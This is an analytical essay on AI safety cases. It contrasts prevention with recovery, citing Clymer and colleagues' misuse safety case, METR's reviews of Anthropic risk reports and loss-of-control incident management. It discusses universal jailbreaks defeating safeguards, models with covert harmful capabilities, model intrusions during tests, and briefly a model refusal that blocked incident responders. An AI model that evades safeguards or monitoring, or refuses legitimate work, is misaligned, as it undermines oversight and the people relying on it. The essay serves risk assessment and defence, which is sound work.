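The figures follow from the formulas for clean tests. No failures in 30,000 conversations gives an upper bound of 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000, which allows up to 200 failures a year. For the attacks, the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or about 22%. For the drills, the lower bound is 0.05^(1/14), or about 81%, so 14 successes in a row support a claim of 80% but not 90%, which would take 29 successes in a row.

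The recovery claim would mean little without the preventive limit of 1,000 database records an hour. Under that limit, a leak that staff stop within four hours exposes at most 4,000 people, whereas an agent with no limit might expose every customer in minutes. The claim also allows up to one fault in five to last longer than four hours, and a leak that ran for a month could expose 720,000 people even with the limit. A careful buyer would ask for a backstop, such as an automatic shutdown when the agent opens an unusual number of records in a day.

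Buyers can check such a claim against events. If three or more of the next five real faults last longer than four hours, they should doubt it, because that would happen only about 6% of the time if staff contained 80% of faults within the limit. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. There are no settled methods for measuring the risk Cotra discusses, that people lose control of AI, but the measurements for a shop's agent exist and cost fairly little.

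### How a misuse safety case counts the response

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) comes fairly close to this two-part form. It describes a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help novices (people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000) cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that the assistant does not raise expected harm by more than a threshold, T.

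The developer estimates the expected harm per year as

R = a × L × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and L is the damage from each successful attempt. The chance that a novice succeeds after investing time t is p(t), and f(t) describes how much time novices are willing to invest. With invented numbers, 20 attempts a year, $50 million in damage per success and an average success rate of 0.1% give an expected harm of $1 million a year. If the success rate would be 0.06% without the assistant, the assistant adds $0.4 million a year to the expected harm.

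Safeguards reduce p(t) by increasing the time novices need. Hired testers record how long they need to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer adds that time to each attempt. If a novice would need 30 days with an unprotected assistant and has to spend another 60 getting round the safeguards, they need 90 days for the same chance of success, and many would presumably give up before then.

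Besides prevention, the risk estimate accounts for the developer's response, because safeguards can stop working after release. The developer promises to keep the testers working throughout the deployment, and to improve the safeguards or restrict access within one month if the estimated risk is on track to exceed the threshold.

Clymer and colleagues check whether one month is fast enough by simulating a deployment in which someone releases a universal jailbreak, a method that works on any request, and all the safeguards fail at once. The risk rises gradually because each attempt takes weeks or months. In their example, the risk takes three months to reach the threshold.

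A straight-line version of this curve shows how the two parts depend on each other. Let U be the added risk while the safeguards work, and g the monthly growth in risk after they fail. The risk stays below the threshold if the time to detect (D) and the time to contain (C), in months, satisfy

D + C < (T − U) / g

Better prevention gives staff more time to respond. If the added risk starts at $0.4 million and grows by $0.2 million a month, staff have three months before it reaches a threshold of $1 million. If weaker safeguards let the added risk start at $0.8 million, they have only one month.

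The claim should state more carefully when the developer's month starts. The promised month starts when the developer identifies the rising risk, but the simulation's three months start when the jailbreak is released. If a correction takes the full month, staff have less than two months to notice the problem. In a footnote, the month covers both noticing and correcting the problem, which is a much stricter promise.

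The evidence for the two parts is also uneven. For prevention, Clymer and colleagues require skilled, well-paid testers with no financial interest in the release. For the one-month response, the only evidence they list is the developer's own policies. But they also recommend practising the response in drills, and they describe a test of automatic repairs. In that test, the developer makes variations of a jailbreak that one tester has found and gives them to other testers, to see how well frequent updates work.

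The argument also assumes that the safeguards stay in place. The evidence for this is again the developer's commitments, plus a judgement that outsiders are unlikely to remove the safeguards. But a developer can also leave them off by mistake. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. The added risk may have been small, because contractors are not the anonymous novices of the example, but the gap lasted eleven months, almost four times as long as the simulated margin.

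Two further assumptions seem optimistic. The first, made in the simulation, is that a public jailbreak doesn't attract new attempts, although the publicity easily could. The second is that restricting access quickly lowers the risk. Novices still have the answers they have already saved, so the risk may stay high for some time after the correction. Clymer and colleagues leave open what to do about harms that someone could cause within days, before any developer could respond.

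### What METR found in Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's published claims combine many kinds of evidence in one rating. To support an overall assessment, an earlier risk report lists "rapid response" among the company's protections against misuse and discusses how the company dealt with universal jailbreaks. In the August 2026 edition, the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February.

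Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that rating with eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. Others concern how likely various kinds of misalignment are and whether Anthropic would prevent or limit the resulting harm. This is more structured than a rating alone, but readers still have to work out which claims the rating depends on.

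Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for the evaluation group METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

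The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but made no redactions. The reviewers say their conclusions did not change during the publication process.

The distinction between limited capability and good safeguards matters because the two last for different lengths of time. For misuse, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) contrasts an "inability safety case", which argues that a model lacks the ability to do the harm, with an argument from measures that control the model. An inability argument can be very strong because it doesn't depend on good filters or alert staff, but it no longer holds once the model or its successor becomes capable enough to do the harm.

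This kind of argument shows signs of weakening. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer register gains in capability. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers another part of the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. When METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on the same subject, it found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

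If Anthropic had instead published separate claims about capability, prevention and recovery, readers could see how much support the safety case would have once the capability claim no longer held. By METR's account, it would probably not have much. METR's doubts about monitoring affect recovery in particular, because staff can't contain a failure they haven't detected.

### Harm that no response can undo

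The most serious objection to recovery claims is that some harm is complete at the moment of failure. If an agent tells a patient to take a fatal dose and the patient takes it at once, a shutdown ten minutes later protects other patients but not that one. In the harm formula, this patient's death is harm fixed at onset.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases its framework on the distinction between prevention and recovery. It uses the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, in which nobody controls an AI system any longer and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher argues that when recovery is extremely costly, people need plans to contain the system, remove the threat and recover, but when recovery is impossible, no such plan can help, so people have to prevent the situation from arising.

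Gruetzemacher calls some of this preventive work "resilience", including hardware that requires cryptographic authorisation before autonomous systems can act, and physical switches that let people shut down energy infrastructure quickly. Such measures could make an otherwise impossible recovery possible, though extremely costly. The shop's limit on database records works similarly on a small scale, because it slows the harm enough for a response to help.

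People may not know in advance which kind of loss a failure would cause. A developer who relies on recovery should therefore have to show that recovery is possible, instead of leaving critics to show that it isn't. The framework also leaves out detection and verification, so a reversible failure might go unnoticed until it is too late to reverse.

Anthropic's August report partly separates these cases. It makes one claim about reversible threats from the company's internal use of models and another about irreversible ones, but judges both "likely to be mitigated". Its appendix also separates checks of records after the event from measures that block an action beforehand. Checks after the event can support a claim about reversible threats, but only blocking measures can support a claim about harm that is complete as soon as it begins.

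The objection limits what a recovery claim can cover, but it also strengthens the case for separate claims about prevention and recovery. With one combined verdict, a good response to reversible failures could hide weak protection against irreversible ones. A developer should list the harms that are complete as soon as they begin, and support its claims about them with evidence that it prevents them or limits how much harm one failure can do.

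Recovery measures can themselves do irreversible harm. Gruetzemacher warns that cutting power to stop an AI system could endanger people on life support, and recommends preparing food, medicine and power supplies for such a shutdown. Officials would be more willing to order a shutdown in time if they knew that society could cope.

### Whether good recovery excuses weak prevention

A company that can fix failures quickly may feel free to release a product that fails often. The best defence of this attitude is Aaron Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988), which contrasts anticipation, or trying to predict and prevent dangers, with resilience, the ability to cope with them once they appear. Since many predicted dangers never happen and many real ones are unexpected, Wildavsky argued that people who try to prevent everything waste resources on the wrong dangers and give up benefits, including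 safety benefits, that they could have found by trial and error. General resources such as knowledge, money and good organisation help against almost any danger.

This argument depends on how well engineers can predict faults. Suppose there are 100 conceivable faults, all equally harmful, and one of them will occur this year. Preventing any one fault costs $10,000, and the company has $200,000. If nobody knows which fault is coming, the company can prevent 20 of the 100 and reduce the expected harm by 20%. Spending the same money on a response team that can avert 80% of the harm from any fault would reduce the expected harm four times as much. But if engineers can name 20 faults that include the real one with 90% probability, preventing those 20 reduces the expected harm by 90%, which is better than the response team can do. Wildavsky accepted that anticipation makes sense where people understand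 a danger well and can predict it.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), written for RAND, draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend tightly on one another. Companies are now adding fast-acting AI agents to such systems. Jackson concludes that countries and firms should aim for the largest benefit after subtracting losses from accidents, and that a late adopter who handles accidents well could overtake an early one who doesn't.

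Supporters of precaution reply that trial and error is acceptable only if people survive the errors. The 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, a standard statement of the precautionary principle, states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective prevention when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. In the example above, if all the harm occurs at onset, the response team averts none of it, while even uninformed prevention averts 20% of it.

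Fairness is also an argument for precaution. When a company learns from its failures, it keeps the benefit while its customers suffer the harm. Jackson's comparison mostly sets aside who gains and who loses within a country, so it doesn't address this argument.

Wildavsky seems right about small, reversible failures of unknown kinds, and the precautionary reply about severe or irreversible ones. A regulator could apply both views by setting separate minimums for prevention and recovery. The shop would have to keep leaks below 1 in 10,000 conversations, however fast its staff responded, and contain repeated leaks within hours, however rare they were. Once it met both minimums, the shop could spend its money where it reduced harm most. A single verdict makes such minimums hard to enforce, because a company can offset a bad result on one with a good result on the other.

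### Testing for failures nobody has imagined

The recovery claim is most valuable for failures that nobody anticipated. The shop's 14 drills can't directly show how staff would cope with such failures, because someone had to think of each fault to write the drill.

Testing staff with withheld faults, which are new to them, comes closest to a repeatable test. As with withheld classes of attack, the people who chose the faults already know them. The test is more convincing if outsiders choose the faults, because the organisation's own engineers probably think like the colleagues who built its alarms. The organisation can use each fault only once, since staff will recognise it next time.

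An unannounced drill can show whether anyone answers an alarm at night and whether the off switch still works, even if the fault is familiar. The organization should therefore report separately whether staff knew when the drill was coming and whether they had seen that kind of failure before.

Past surprises are the only failures that were certainly novel when they occurred, but there are usually too few for a firm conclusion. If staff contained all of the last three within four hours, the same formula supports a success rate of only about 37%, and even that assumes the three were independent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four intrusions by its models, but these are closer to one surprise than to four, because all occurred in tests that one partner had built and a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. The record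 also omits surprises that nobody has discovered.

Clymer and colleagues' simulation avoids part of the problem by assuming that all the safeguards fail, whatever the cause, and estimating how long staff have before the risk becomes unacceptable. The shop could likewise assume that its agent is leaking as fast as the database allows and time how long staff need to cut it off. That would test containment of almost any leak through the agent, known or novel. It wouldn't show whether staff would notice the leak, so detection will remain the most uncertain part of the claim.

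A developer can combine all four kinds of evidence, but should state which kind each figure comes from. If staff contained 14 of 14 withheld faults, that is an observed result. Predicting from it that staff will contain 80% of novel failures requires assuming that future failures will resemble those faults, which nobody can fully test beforehand.

### When prevention and recovery conflict

A measure that improves prevention can make recovery harder, or the other way round. For example, refusals kept commercial models from analysing attack logs for Hugging Face's responders. Conversation logs help staff find out when a leak began, but they also add to the data that can leak.

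Frequent updates can improve recovery but weaken prevention. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer updates its models every 24 hours to close newly found jailbreaks, so each attack works for less time. But each update also has a small risk of introducing a new fault, and that risk adds up over a year of daily updates.

Developers can reduce some of these conflicts. Clymer and colleagues mention giving authenticated groups, such as university virologists, access to capabilities that other users can't use. A developer could give verified incident responders the same kind of access. An attacker who stole a responder's account would also get past the refusals, so the developer would have to include stolen accounts in its attack tests.

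Separate claims about prevention and recovery are still useful when the two conflict, because a developer who measured only one would be unlikely to notice the conflict. The developer should check every important change against both. For example, stricter refusals might stop two attacks a year but add a day to each investigation. To decide whether to adopt them, the developer needs to estimate the harm from both effects, and an attack success rate alone isn't enough to do that.

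### When one total is enough

If a developer can estimate total expected harm, as in the example of Systems A and B, some decisions do not require reporting the parts separately. An insurer that covers thousands of similar shops against wrong refunds mainly needs to know the average yearly cost, because the harm is all in dollars, failures are frequent enough to count, and the insurer can spread an unlucky year over many customers. The developer described by Clymer and colleagues also needs a single figure to compare with a threshold.

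A total for expected harm is much less useful once conditions change. Suppose two shops each expect to harm 400 people a year. In the first, all the harm occurs when an incident begins, while in the second it all builds up as staff respond. If both shops cut their night shift and response times double, the first still harms 400 people and the second harms 800. A buyer who saw only the totals could not have predicted this difference.

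A total also needs a common unit. Sienicki and Sienicki define a gap between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to control them:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

They add that neither quantity has an agreed scale, so the formula is conceptual shorthand and can't be calculated. A shop has a milder form of this problem when it adds up the harm from leaked addresses and wrong refunds. It can put a price on a leaked address, but a customer hiding from a violent former partner would set that price far higher than most customers would.

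Novel failures are even harder to include, because their rate and severity are partly guesses. A developer that publishes a total should therefore also publish its parts, and give the total with and without the allowance for novel failures. If a developer expects its system to harm 400 people, and 350 of those come from the allowance, the total depends mostly on the developer's judgement, however many prompts it has tested.
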